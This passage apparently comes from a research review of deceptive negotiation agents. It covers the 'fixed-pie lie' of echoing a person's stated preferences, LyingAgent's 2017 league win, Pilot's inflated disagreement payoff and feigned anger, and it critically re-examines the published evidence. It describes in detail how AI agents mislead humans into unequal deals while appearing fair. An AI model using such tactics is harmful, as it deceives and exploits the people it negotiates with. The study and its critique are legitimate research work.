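| Person's ranking | Best fair-looking deal for the agent | Agent's true points |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, bananas, pears | Agent takes the pear and the banana | 5 |
| Apples, pears, bananas | Agent takes the pear and the banana | 5 |
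| Pears, apples, bananas | Agent takes only the pear | 3 |

If the agent asks for both the pear and the banana, it will probably get 5 points. But if the person likes pears best, the request will look unfair and they'll refuse, leaving the agent with nothing when it could have had 3, so its worst possible regret is 3. If the agent asks only for the pear, its worst possible regret is 2, because it might have had 5. Asking whether the person prefers apples to pears can reduce the regret to zero, because the agent will then know which offer to make without needing to know how bananas compare with pears. In this method, called minimax regret, the agent keeps asking the questions that most reduce the worst possible regret, and stops once that regret falls below a set threshold.

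Gratch and colleagues assume, however, that people will go on answering the agent's questions only if it tells them something in return, and it has to do this before it knows which lie it will need. Suppose the agent says that it likes apples best, when it really likes them least, and then learns that the person also likes them least. It had planned to trade the apples away, but the person doesn't want them. The agent must now either accept the apples or admit that it lied.

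An agent using the fixed-pie lie waits for the person to state a preference, then claims to share it. If the person says that they prefer apples to oranges, the agent replies that it does too. Because it only repeats preferences the person has already stated, its statements are always consistent with the ranking it will eventually want to claim. The drawback is that the agent may be lying from its first reply and can't easily return to honesty later.

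Gratch and colleagues simulated this agent alongside two others that asked questions the same way but replied differently. One was evasive and chose the statements that would help the other side least. If asked about A and B, it might reply that it preferred C to D. The other was honest and chose the most helpful statements it could. The task had five items, which the agent and its simulated opponent ranked in opposite orders. The opponent always told the truth and refused any offer that looked unfair given what the agent had said. The agent asked between one and ten questions (ten were enough to compare every pair of items) and then made one offer.

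Both misleading agents did better than the honest one when there were only a few questions. With all ten questions, which revealed the opponent's full ranking, the fixed-pie lie did best. With intermediate numbers of questions, the honest agent sometimes did best. The evasive agent did not beat the one that simply echoed its opponent, even though it searched the possible statements more systematically. Early on, it had too little information to identify valuable lies, and it could commit itself to statements that limited its later choices.

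The simulation covers only one pair of rankings, in which the two sides had as much to gain from trade as possible, so it is better evidence that echoing avoids the trap than that lying generally helps the agent. The middle-range result is interesting because people on IAGO have ten minutes and may not answer ten questions. An agent that knows only half of the person's ranking might do better to tell the truth.

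### What the model takes for granted

The agent's calculations depend on the person answering truthfully. If the person in the four-item task lied first and claimed to like iron best and spices least, the agent would conclude that the person's preferences matched its own. By copying the person's stated ranking, it would then reveal its true one, and the person could use the fixed-pie lie against it, taking 41 points and leaving it 26. To do this, the person would have to guess the agent's ranking correctly, and earlier competitions suggest that most people don't try. Gratch and colleagues propose a way to analyse negotiations in which both sides deceive. One side first publishes a false set of preferences, much as a car maker publishes list prices for its option packages, and the other side then responds.

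The model also assumes that an agent's score is the sum of its points for each item. This rules out claims such as "I get a bonus if I get all three apples", which would make an agent's refusal to give up even one apple seem reasonable. The model leaves out false claims about the disagreement payoff too. The fixed-pie lie is therefore the best of the lies that the model allows, but human liars can also use lies that it leaves out.

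Fairness is open to manipulation too. The model assumes that people want equal payoffs, but Gratch and colleagues point out that people may also think the needier side, or the side with more power or resources, should get more. A liar who could talk about need as well as rankings might persuade someone that an unequal deal was fair.

The model's most unrealistic assumption is probably that the agent asks its questions and then makes a single final offer, which the person accepts or rejects. Real negotiators mix questions with offers and counteroffers, and they don't simply accept what the agent tells them. Someone might ask the agent whether it prefers bananas to gold before revealing anything about their own tastes. The agent would then have to guess, tell the truth or change the subject. But the person could change the subject too, and the agent may never learn what it needs to know.

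None of this shows whether people would fall for the lie. Gratch and colleagues tested it on people with a scripted dialogue in the same paper, and *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017) tested it in live negotiations on IAGO.

### People lying face to face

The model was meant to describe human liars as well as guide artificial ones. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch (2016) compared it with many face-to-face negotiations between people. They acknowledged that its assumptions might be too restrictive for real settings. Still, they found that it captured how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair, even though nobody had told these people to take turns or stop at one offer. They also found that deceptive negotiators gave off signals that an algorithm could use to detect them.

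This supports the model as a description of what successful liars do. It's weaker evidence that lying made them successful, because the experimenters did not decide who would lie. People who choose to lie may also be more ambitious or better at bargaining, as O'Connor and Carnevale's result about aspirations suggests.

*Multimodal Approach for Automatic Recognition of Machiavellianism* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2015), an earlier study from the same laboratory, suggests what might signal deception. In the study, 113 pairs of people divided three crates of records, two lamps and a painting, with better deals earning more tickets in a $100 lottery. The painting was worth nothing to one member of each pair, who could pretend to want it and then trade it away. Before negotiating, everyone completed a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the tendency to use other people for one's own ends.

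To measure misrepresentation, Nazari and colleagues estimated each person's preferences twice, once from what the person said they liked and once from the offers they made. They then counted how often the two estimates disagreed about which of two possible deals was better. The more often the estimates disagreed, the less trustworthy they considered the person. The method doesn't require knowing someone's true preferences, so a negotiator could in principle use it on an opponent.

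The more Machiavellian half of the participants scored higher on this measure than the other half (0.15 against 0.12, p = 0.024) and earned more points (62.6 against 57.2, p = 0.012). Both differences are modest, between a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation, and Nazari and colleagues tested many other features, such as voice pitch and use of the future tense. People can also score high without being dishonest, because changing their mind or speaking carelessly produces the same mismatch.

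Even so, we would expect the fixed-pie lie to produce this mismatch. A liar who wants iron has to say they like spices best and then ask for iron, or the lie gains them nothing. A single offer like this can look generous, but over several rounds it becomes harder to explain why someone keeps giving up the item they claim to like best and never tries to get it back.

### Offering the mirror image

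Asking the other side what it wants may make matters worse, even though it is the obvious defence. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, ran two negotiation studies and found that direct questions were particularly effective at reducing lies of omission but might increase outright false statements. An agent scripted to echo the person's preferences would readily answer every such question by claiming to want the same things.

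Gratch and colleagues suggest making a counteroffer instead. When the woman proposes to take the apples and leave the oranges, the man can offer her the oranges and take the apples himself. He values all the fruit equally, so he gets $15 either way. If she also likes all the fruit equally, as she claims, she should be just as content with the oranges. In fact they are worth nothing to her, so she must either accept a deal no better than walking away or go back on what she said.

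The same test works with the four items:

| Division | Agent's points by its own claim | Agent's true points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal | 24 | 41 | 26 |
| The mirror image | 26 | 9 | 24 |

By the preferences it stated, the agent should prefer the mirror image, which gives it 2 more points than it asked for. An agent that decides by its true points would lose 32 by accepting. If it refuses, the person has good reason to think it cares more about iron and gold than it admitted, and can then propose the trade that gives each side 35.

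A refusal doesn't prove that the agent is lying. An honest agent might rank the items in the same order as the person but hardly care which ones it gets. It would then refuse the mirror image because it prefers its original thirteen units to seven. The person can allow for this by asking how much more the agent values spices than iron, or by offering a swap of one unit for one. An agent that preferred spices even slightly would give up a bar of iron for a shipment of them.

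The defence also goes wrong if the liar accepts the mirror image. Mell and Gratch set the disagreement payoff at 4 points, so an agent forced to choose between the mirror image and no deal would do better to take its 9 points and keep up the pretence. The person would then have 24 points, for a joint total of 33 out of a possible 70. Proposing the mirror image early is therefore safer, because either side can still change its mind.

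Few people are likely to think of this unprompted, since it means proposing a deal they don't particularly want in order to see how the other side reacts. In *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*, an article by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, where the three worked, Gratch said future experiments should teach participants how and when to make counteroffers.

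## How much the fixed-pie lie gained against people

In theory, the fixed-pie lie earns an agent 41 points in the four-item task, instead of the 35 it could get by trading honestly. In practice, people may not believe the agent, may refuse an offer that looks greedy, or may run out of time. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried the lie on people in a questionnaire experiment in 2016 and in two IAGO studies in 2017. An agent built around the lie won the points prize in the first Human-Agent League, also in 2017. The lie made an unequal deal easier for people to accept, but it is much less clear how many points it added.

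### One offer, judged on paper

Gratch and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine dividing a basket of fruit with someone. Each participant read a scripted dialogue in which the opponent asked what they liked and then proposed a division. Participants said whether they would accept it and rated the offer and the opponent on five-point scales.

Every participant read the same proposal, but what the opponent said about its own preferences varied across three versions. In one, it claimed to share each of the participant's preferences, so it seemed to be offering half of a fixed total. In another, it stated its true preferences, so an attentive participant could see that there was more to share and that the opponent was keeping the extra. In the third, it asked its questions but revealed nothing about its preferences.

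| What the opponent revealed | Accepted | Fairness of offer | Satisfaction | Trust in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim to share the person's preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Its true preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The lying opponent did significantly better than either of the others on acceptance and fairness. The differences in satisfaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.065 and p = 0.091), and trust in the opponent hardly varied. Since all the participants would have received the same fruit, those who refused were presumably reacting to what they thought the opponent was getting. The lie seems to have worked by making the offer look fair.

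The silent opponent did no better than one that openly admitted to a greedy offer. If the fixed-pie bias were enough by itself, silence would have worked about as well as the lie, because people with the bias should have seen the silent opponent's offer as an even split. Gratch and colleagues' explanation is that people expect something in return when they reveal their preferences, and judge an offer less fair when they get nothing.

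Gratch and colleagues report 75 participants, but their test statistics exactly fit acceptances of 23 out of 26, 15 out of 26 and 15 out of 27, which makes 79 people. With groups of that size, the 31-point gap in acceptance between the lie and the truth has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 53 points. The fairness tests are harder to reconstruct. They have 25 degrees of freedom, but two separate groups of 26 would give 50, so their p-values deserve less confidence.

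How much a liar gains depends on what an honest negotiator would have done instead. Suppose the stakes were those of the apples-and-oranges example, in which the woman's greedy proposal is worth $30 to her if the man accepts and nothing if he refuses. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, she would average about $26.50 by lying and $17.30 by making the same proposal after telling the truth, so the lie would gain her about $9. But an honest negotiator could propose the fair division instead, which is worth $20 to her. She would average $20 if everyone accepted it, so the lie would gain her at least $6.50 over honest, fair negotiation. None of the participants judged a fair division, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would accept one.

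An imaginary offer also costs nothing to refuse. The participants couldn't haggle, and a "no" didn't leave them any poorer.

### The same demand in live bargaining

In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, participants bargained with a live agent on IAGO and could also lie. They divided four bars each of gold, silver, copper and iron. A bar of gold was worth 4 points to the person and 1 to the agent, and a bar of iron was worth 1 to the person and 4 to the agent. Silver was worth 3 to both and copper 2 to both. The only useful trade was therefore gold for iron. If the person got all the gold and the agent all the iron, their scores totaled 52 points however they split the silver and copper, and an equal division gave each 26. If they failed to agree, each got 4.

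Nazari, Lucas and Gratch used four versions of one agent. Each version either stated its true preferences or echoed the person's, and the smallest share of the combined points it would accept was either 50% or 60%. All the versions told people that sharing information mattered, asked what they liked and, like Pinocchio, challenged contradictory answers. Of the 223 people recruited, 11 couldn't correctly report which items were worth most and least to them. The analysis covers the other 212, or about 53 per version if the groups were equal.

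This tests the lie much better than the questionnaire does, because it compares versions of the same agent. The 60% threshold also happens to be almost exactly the most the lie can disguise in this task. The table shows the efficient deal that just meets each version's threshold, and how that deal would look to someone who believed the agent's statements.

| Version of the agent | True points (agent, person) | Apparent points (agent, person) |
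|---|---|---|
| Honest, accepts 50% | 26, 26 | 26, 26 |
| Honest, accepts 60% | 32, 20 | 32, 20 |
| Lying, accepts 50% | 26, 26 | 14, 26 |
| Lying, accepts 60% | 32, 20 | 20, 20 |

The agent gets its 32 points by taking all the iron and silver and half the copper. If iron were its least favourite metal, as it claims, this share would be worth only 20 points to it, the same as the person's share.

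People reacted roughly as one would expect from the right-hand column. They made the most counteroffers to the honest agent that wanted 60%, and were less satisfied with it than with the other three. They did not resist the demanding agent that lied in this way. The interaction between honesty and demand was significant for both counteroffers (p = 0.01) and satisfaction (p < 0.001).

Overall, people rated the lying agents about as honest as the truthful ones. But they gave lower honesty ratings to the truthful agent that demanded 60% and the lying agent that settled for 50% (p < 0.001 for the interaction, d = 0.63). They thought the truthful agent that demanded 60% was less honest than the liar that made the same demand. The lying agent that settled for 50% pretended to value gold highly, gave the person all of it, and appeared to end up with 14 points to the person's 26. Participants also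 thought this agent was less strategic. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch conclude that people distrust an agent that gives up too much as well as one that gives up too little, so a liar should appear fair but not generous.

The abstract concludes that the exploitative agent "wins more points while appearing fair and honest". The results support the claim about appearing fair and honest well for the lying agent that wanted 60%. The claim about points needs more caution, because the honest, demanding agent also held out for 60% and only 6 of the 212 negotiations ended without a deal. Nearly everyone who faced that honest agent must eventually have let it have at least 60%, though they argued more and liked the result less. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch compare the four versions on counteroffers and ratings, not on average points.

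Their figures put a rough limit on what the lie can have earned. If all six breakdowns happened to the honest agent that wanted 60%, it would have made 47 deals at 32 points and got 4 points six times, for an average of about 29. A lying agent that always got 32 points would be 3 points ahead. If the breakdowns were spread evenly over the four versions, the lie would have gained the agent nothing by preventing breakdowns. An agent that lied and demanded 60% would be 6 points ahead of an honest one that settled for 50%, but an honest agent could apparently gain 3 to 6 points just by demanding 60%.

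(This assumes that each agent reached efficient deals at its threshold. The threshold was a share, so a clumsier division of 24 points to 16 would also have met it. If the honest agent ended up with more deals like that, the lie gained more than these figures suggest.)

In the questionnaire, 42% of people refused a greedy offer from an honest opponent, while on IAGO hardly anyone walked away from one. People on IAGO had time to argue before giving in, but much of the difference is probably due to what they stood to lose by refusing. A person who turned down the 32–20 deal and couldn't get a better one would have 4 points instead of 20. If this explanation is right, the 30-percentage-point rise in acceptance on the questionnaire is a poor guide to what a liar would gain when the other side has something to lose.

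### Demands too large to disguise

Nazari, Lucas and Gratch thought people had been so satisfied that the agents could push harder. They raised the thresholds to 69% and 76% and repeated the experiment with 114 new participants, excluding one who failed the check on item values. In this task, the agent gets 69% of the points if the person gets only the four bars of gold, a division of 36 to 16. If the agent also takes one of those bars, the division is 37 to 12, or about 76% for the agent.

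Even to someone who believes the lie that the agent wants gold most, such deals plainly seem to favour the agent. They appear to be worth 24 points to the agent and 16 to the person, or 28 and 12, which is less lopsided than the truth.

People again made fewer counteroffers to the lying agents, an average of 1.90 against 3.22 for the truthful ones (p = 0.006). But this time lying had no detectable effect on how satisfied people were (p = 0.46) or how honest they thought the agent was (p = 0.31). They tended to be less satisfied with the agents that wanted 76% than with those that wanted 69% (3.77 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), though the difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.10).

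Nazari, Lucas and Gratch treat a counteroffer as a sign of dissatisfaction. In their first study, counteroffers and dissatisfaction rose and fell together, but here they didn't, which suggests another explanation. A person who believes that both sides value everything alike can't see any trade that would help both, so they have little to propose except a bigger share for themselves. They may stop making offers because they see no point in continuing, not because they're content. The lie would still help the agent by ending the search for a better deal, but it wouldn't leave the person feeling well treated.

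Negotiations ended without agreement much more often, 16% of the time compared with 3% in the first study. The 16% is 18 failures among the 113 people analysed. The paper gives the total as 109, but that number appears to be carried over from the statistical tests. An agent that gets 36 or 37 points five times out of six and 4 points the rest of the time averages about 31, which is about as good as demanding 32 and almost always getting it. The more extreme demands may therefore have earned these agents little or nothing extra on average, although Nazari, Lucas and Gratch describe them as having achieved higher gains.

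The paper doesn't report how the 18 failures divided between lying and truthful agents. That split would be the most useful figure here, because these demands were large enough for the lie to affect whether there was a deal at all. The paper does note that few participants tried offering the agent what it claimed to want.

### LyingAgent wins the league

The 2017 Human-Agent League measured points directly. ANAC (2017) lists Zahra Nazari's LyingAgent as the winner in that category, with Siqi Chen's Agent Cena in second place. The organisers assigned 25 people to each of five submitted agents and to Pinocchio, the truthful baseline. They later dropped ten people because an agent had crashed, and didn't replace them. Mell and colleagues base their analyses of LyingAgent's scores on 21 people.

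LyingAgent was friendly and relied on the fixed-pie lie. Cena, by contrast, opened by demanding 90% of the total value, conceded slowly, and sped up in the last three minutes. It backed its demands with tough remarks and negative emotions, but it tried to give people their most valuable item first.

LyingAgent scored 9.64 points more than Pinocchio on average (p < 0.001), and Cena scored 6.86 more (p < 0.01). The 2.78-point gap between LyingAgent and Cena wasn't statistically significant, but with only about two dozen people per agent, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

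The following year's league allows a rough estimate of LyingAgent's 9.64-point gain as a percentage. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that Pinocchio averaged 72.82 points over three negotiations, or about 24 in each, and that these negotiations mirrored the structure of the 2017 task. If Pinocchio also averaged about 24 points in 2017, LyingAgent's gain was about 40% and Cena's about 28%. The comparison is loose because the later negotiations lasted seven minutes instead of ten and each person met the same agent three times. LyingAgent's gain would be 48% if Pinocchio had averaged 20 points in 2017, and 34% if it had averaged 28.

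According to Mell and colleagues, LyingAgent convinced people that they were getting a fair deal when the division was much closer to 70/30. But a 70/30 division would have looked somewhat unequal even to someone who believed the lie. The league's rules guaranteed that each side would score the same total, say 100 points, if it got every item. An agent with 70% of the combined points can have at most 100, which leaves the person with at most 43. Someone who believed the lie would think that the agent had the rest, at least 57. So either the typical division was less lopsided than 70/30, or people accepted deals that they could see were somewhat unequal. Both are plausible, since a person who held out too long would get only the disagreement payoff.

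### When LyingAgent did well

Mell and colleagues checked the logs for signs that LyingAgent depended on knowing what people wanted. They used the number of true statements people made about their preferences as a proxy for how well the agent understood them. LyingAgent scored more points when people made more preference statements (p = 0.027) and fewer when it made more offers (p = 0.001).

The two factors also interacted (p = 0.044). When LyingAgent made many offers, it did better if the person had revealed a lot, and much worse if they hadn't. This fits the theory, in which the agent needs to know the person's ranking to choose its lie, and repeated offers can expose a mismatch between what it says and what it asks for.

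None of the other agents showed a similar benefit from preference statements, and Elphaba, another entrant, did worse the more statements it received (p = 0.036). Mell and colleagues take this to mean that most entrants didn't make good use of the information.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from 21 people and from analyses chosen after the results were in. People decided for themselves how much to reveal. Cooperative people may talk freely about their preferences and also accept an agent's proposals, and any agent that keeps trying makes more offers to stubborn people. Either tendency would produce some of the same correlations even if nobody believed a lie. The relationship between offers and points was also positive for Cena (p = 0.027), so making many offers wasn't bad for agents in general.

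People found LyingAgent less likeable than Pinocchio, the truthful agent. After the negotiation, they rated on seven-point scales how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent, and whether they would negotiate with it again. Pinocchio scored highest. Wotan, which won the likeability prize, scored 1.18 points lower than Pinocchio, and Elphaba, the runner-up, scored 1.47 points lower. LyingAgent ranked below both, so it scored at least 1.47 points below Pinocchio. People noticed some difference between being lied to by LyingAgent and being treated generously by Pinocchio, even if they couldn't have said what it was.

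For every agent except LyingAgent, people tended to like the agent less when it took a larger share of the points. This relationship was significant for Cena (p = 0.003) and Wotan (p < 0.001). People liked LyingAgent slightly more when it took a larger share, but the relationship was not significant. We would expect this if people couldn't tell how much they had lost, because their losses wouldn't affect their ratings.

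This result could also come from a mixture of people who believed the lie and people who didn't. Believers would give up more points and think well of the agent, while the others would give up fewer and think badly of it. Mell and colleagues observed that people's ratings of LyingAgent varied a great deal, and that it did well when people believed its lie. If this explanation is right, the lie was risky, and LyingAgent's average score combined some very good results with some poor ones.

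### Separating the lie from the bargaining

The comparison with Pinocchio doesn't isolate the gain from lying, because LyingAgent and Pinocchio also differed in other ways. Pinocchio waited for the person to propose something, then responded with a fair partial offer, giving away one item at a time until none were left. An agent that actively pursues a larger share can be expected to do better than that, whether or not it lies.

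Pinocchio was also a weak baseline for measuring a strategy, since it was the only one of Mell and Gratch's four truthful agents to score less than its partners. The size of LyingAgent's lead, around 40%, also suggests this. Compared with an honest agent that gets an equal share of an efficient deal, the lie can raise an agent's score by only 17% in the four-item task and 23% in the gold-and-iron task. The league's task was different, and its points might have made the lie more profitable, but it is more likely that Pinocchio earned less than a capable honest agent would have.

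Agent Cena is the best available evidence on how much the lie itself gained. Its description mentions aggression but no false claims about its preferences, and it achieved 71% of LyingAgent's gain over the baseline agent, Pinocchio. LyingAgent's advantage was 9.64 points over Pinocchio but only 2.78 over Cena, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. In the 2018 league, the winning agent used traded favours and a tough last round to beat Pinocchio by 23%.

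The lie wasn't necessarily worth 2.78 points. Cena's aggression was a separate tactic, with benefits and drawbacks that LyingAgent didn't share. A polite, honest agent with the same demands might have scored more or less than Cena. LyingAgent may also have been able to ask for so much only because its lie made the requests look reasonable. If so, it would be a mistake to credit the gain to tough bargaining. The league's results can't isolate the effect of the lie, because every agent differed from the others in several ways.

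LyingAgent's win also calls for some caution because the agent came from the institute that ran the platform. Gratch, Nazari's co-author on the theory of the lie, helped to write up the league, and Mell (2017) congratulated Nazari on the win in *IAGO Platform*, the software's home page at the same institute. There is no sign that LyingAgent was built with advance knowledge of the secret task. Nazari's experience is a more realistic concern. *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* appeared three days after the winners' announcement, so she had probably tested her agents on many of its 325 analysed participants before the league's results were known. Other teams may have submitted less polished agents, which could explain part of LyingAgent's lead.

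The evidence doesn't show how many points the lie itself gained against people. *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* isolated the lie, but it fixed each agent's demand in advance and didn't compare the agents' points. The league compared points, but without separating the lie's effect from that of other differences between agents.

### What a clean comparison would hold constant

A cleaner experiment could use the agent from *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, which already has a setting that switches between true and false preference statements. Everything else would stay the same: its tone and facial expressions, the questions it asks, its opening demand, how fast it concedes and what it accepts. The honest agent would also have to wait for the person to speak first, as the liar must, because speaking first could set off a useful exchange and make the two agents harder to compare.

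Holding the demand constant also biases the comparison, however. A demand of 60% favors the lying agent because the honest agent has to defend a division that its own statements reveal to be unequal. At 50%, the lying agent appears to be giving its points away, which favors the honest agent. The two agents would probably do best with different demands.

One solution is to test both versions at several thresholds, such as 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and to score each breakdown at the disagreement payoff. The gain from lying would be the difference between the lying agent's best average and the honest agent's best average. This is the strictest honest baseline, because it lets the truthful agent bargain as hard as is profitable. For example, if an honest agent averaged 26 points at the 50% threshold and 29 at 60%, while a liar averaged 31 at 60%, the lie would be worth 2 points. Comparing the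 liar with the honest agent at 50% would overstate the gain as 5 points.

The experimenters would also need to record each person's score and ask people afterwards which items they thought the agent wanted. The published ratings cover satisfaction, liking, honesty, fairness and strategy, but none shows whether anyone believed the lie. If a person gave up the iron because they were bored, and not because they thought the agent was making a sacrifice, the lie did not cause the concession.

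Testing all of this would take more people than the league had. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, an experiment would need about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. Testing two versions of the agent at five thresholds would take ten groups, or about 850 people, which is 2.6 times as many as Nazari, Lucas and Gratch analysed in their two studies combined.

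## Bluffs about the worst acceptable deal, and feigned emotions

The fixed-pie lie misstates what the items are worth to the agent. A negotiator can also tell the truth about its priorities but lie about when it would walk away. For example, someone who would take $100 for a bicycle says that she can't go below $130. She overstates her reservation value, a bluff that works even when the two sides are bargaining only over price. A buyer who believes her may pay more, but may also give up on a sale that would have suited them both.

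### A seller who would take 50

Suppose a seller would accept any price of 50 or more. The buyer's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100, and he reports it truthfully. If the minimum price the seller states is above the buyer's value, they don't trade. Otherwise, they trade at the price midway between the two.

If the seller is honest, they always trade. The average price is 62.5, and each side gains 12.5 on average. If she states a floor of *s* instead, her average gain is

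[1,250 + 50(*s* − 50) − 1.5(*s* − 50)²] / 100,

which is highest when *s* is 66.7.

| Stated floor | Negotiations that fail | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | None | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 20% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 66.7 | 33% | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| 75 | 50% | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| 83.3 | 67% | 12.5 | 1.4 |

By claiming a floor of 66.7, she raises the price by 8.3 in the two-thirds of negotiations that still succeed, which earns her an extra 5.6 per negotiation, averaged over all negotiations. The sales she loses would have earned her only 1.4 per negotiation, because they are the ones with the least to share. On average, she gains 4.2, the buyer loses 6.9, and the remaining 2.8 goes to nobody. Claiming a floor of 60 earns her almost as much and loses only one sale in five. If she claims a floor above 83.3, she earns less than she would by telling the truth.

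She could also bargain hard without lying by naming a price and refusing to discuss it. The best such price is 75, which half of the buyers would pay. It earns her 12.5 on average, no more than an honest compromise does. The false floor earns more because it exploits the buyer's honesty, since the price still rises with what he says the item is worth to him.

The fixed-pie lie doesn't in itself rule out a deal. In the four-item task, it produces a 41–26 division that still gives both sides far more than the 4 points they would get without a deal, though the person may still refuse. The seller who claims a floor of 66.7, however, has to turn away a buyer who values the item at 60, although a price of 55 would have given each of them a gain of 5. If she relents as he is leaving, she saves the sale but shows him that her floor was false.

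### When both sides exaggerate

Buyers don't usually announce the most they would pay. In the bargaining model that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson published in 1983, a buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer bids less than the most they would pay, and the seller asks for more than the least they would accept.

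Suppose the seller's floor and the buyer's value can each be anything from 50 to 100, and each side knows only its own. In the model's best-known equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, a seller with floor *c* asks for 62.5 + ⅔(*c* − 50), and a buyer with value *v* bids 54.2 + ⅔(*v* − 50). They trade only if the item is worth at least 12.5 more to the buyer than to the seller.

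A seller with a floor of 50 therefore asks for 62.5 and fails to sell in one negotiation in four. She gains 14.1 on average and the buyer gains 9.4. By shading his bid, the buyer gets much more than the 5.6 that a truthful buyer gets from a lying seller. If the seller asked for her true floor while buyers went on shading, she would average about 10. Exaggerating still gains her about 4 points, but some of that now offsets what she would have lost to the buyer's shading.

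Neither side has strictly lied in this model, because the numbers are bids and not statements about limits. The bids also don't have to leave either side with a false belief. A buyer who knows the seller's strategy and sees her ask for 62.5 can work out that her floor is 50, but by then both bids are final and the sale may already be lost.

### Pilot, and agents that might have bluffed

Chawla and Lucas won the 2020 Human-Agent League with an agent called Pilot. If a person asked Pilot about its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal, it gave 1.5 times the true number. Chawla and Lucas reasoned that this would strengthen its bargaining position.

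So small a lie probably couldn't gain the agent much on IAGO. Suppose that in the four-item task, the person wants both sides to gain equally over walking away. If the agent claims that its disagreement payoff is 6 instead of 4, the efficient 35–35 division appears to gain the agent 29 points and the person 31. Giving the agent one more shipment of bananas would make the division 37–32 and the apparent gains 31 and 28, which is less equal, so the person would have no reason to give up anything. To justify the 41–26 division that the fixed-pie lie produces, the agent would have to claim a disagreement payoff of 19, almost five times the true value. The 2020 league's point values may have been different, but when the disagreement payoff is small compared with what a deal is worth, a modest exaggeration will generally have little effect and is unlikely to prevent a deal.

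Pilot's win doesn't show whether the lie helped, because the agent also used other tactics. It made only complete offers, to save time, and waited to ask for a favour until people had told it some of their preferences. If they agreed to the favour, it followed up with a complete offer that greatly benefited itself. Chawla and Lucas didn't test a version that told the truth about its disagreement payoff. They also didn't report how many people asked about that payoff, and only those who asked heard the lie.

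Other entrants had the same opportunity to bluff. Both sides had a disagreement payoff in the 2017 league, but Mell and colleagues describe no agent that misstated its own. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* that the two highest-scoring agents in 2019 succeeded by controlling the procedure. Draft made people describe their preferences in a set order, and Dona had them answer its questions with the emoji buttons. People mostly followed these rules, so the agents got information without needing to bluff.

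Agents built before IAGO came no closer to a test. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) reviews several that played against people. The oldest, Diplomat, played the board game Diplomacy, in which players make alliances and can mislead one another. Adjustable personality traits and a random element determined whether it kept its agreements. Most human players couldn't tell which player was the program, but games took so long that its designers ran too few to establish how well it did. In any case, breaking an agreement is different from lying about a limit, because a broken promise misleads people about what the agent will do, and they find out when it does something else.

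Other designers used Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured squares by handing in chips of matching colours, and trade for the chips they lack. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes a version in which players could reveal private information before two rounds of offers, but only truthfully, so an agent could withhold information but not lie. An agent named SIGAL, which had learned from data how people respond to offers, revealed its information gradually and outscored people. Agents that followed a game-theoretic equilibrium did worse than people. They made very selfish offers in the last round, most of which people rejected. The offers affected the scores more than the information players revealed.

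Kraus also describes what can happen when an agent won't budge. In preliminary experiments on a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, an agent that followed its equilibrium strategy kept proposing the same terms. People became frustrated, and the negotiations often ended without agreement. Its designers then let the agent open with a higher demand than it expected to get and settle for somewhat less than its equilibrium terms. This version scored more than people in both roles, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. An agent that bluffed about its floor and stood by the bluff would look much like the inflexible version. (Firmness isn't the only way to lose deals. Lin and Kraus report that AutONA, which haggled over price and quantity, left many negotiations unfinished because it wasn't aggressive enough.)

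The published work on IAGO, the Human-Agent League and these earlier agents includes no controlled test of a false reservation value against people. Experimental economists have long studied price bargaining and may have run such a test.

The seller's example suggests that a test should use a disagreement payoff large enough for a bluff to matter. It should also count failed negotiations as well as prices, because counting only completed sales makes a bluff look better. The seller's bluff also raises the standard deviation of her results from 7.2 to 12.4. If people behaved as the truthful buyer does, an experiment would need about 95 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting her 4.2-point gain.

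### Anger as a hint about limits

An agent can also suggest a limit without stating one, by appearing angry. Psychologists have often found that people concede more to an angry negotiator than to a happy one. The usual explanation is that people take anger to mean the other side has high limits, so they concede to avoid getting no deal. They take happiness to mean the other side would settle for less, so they hold out.

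De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, tested whether an agent's displays of emotion affect how much people concede. They recruited 150 people from a business school's pool of volunteers and told them to expect a computer agent. Each participant played a seller of mobile phones and negotiated the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract for up to 760 points. In three of the six rounds, the agent reacted to the person's offer with anger, happiness or no emotion. Some people saw an animated face and others read a message, such as "I am starting to get really angry". They measured how far people lowered their demands between the first and last rounds.

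People conceded 151 points to the angry agents on average, 100 to the neutral ones and 48 to the happy ones. Faces and messages worked about equally well. The difference between anger and happiness was significant (p < 0.01), but the difference between anger and neutrality was not (p = 0.159, 95% confidence interval about −6 to 108 points). The experiment therefore supports an advantage of anger over happiness more strongly than an advantage over neutrality.

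Every agent made the same six offers whatever its mood, starting at 110 points for the person and rising to 285, so the angry agents were no closer to their limits than the happy ones. If people inferred an agent's limits from its mood, some of their inferences were wrong. In that case the displays misrepresented the agent's reservation value, if a display is judged by what a person would infer from it.

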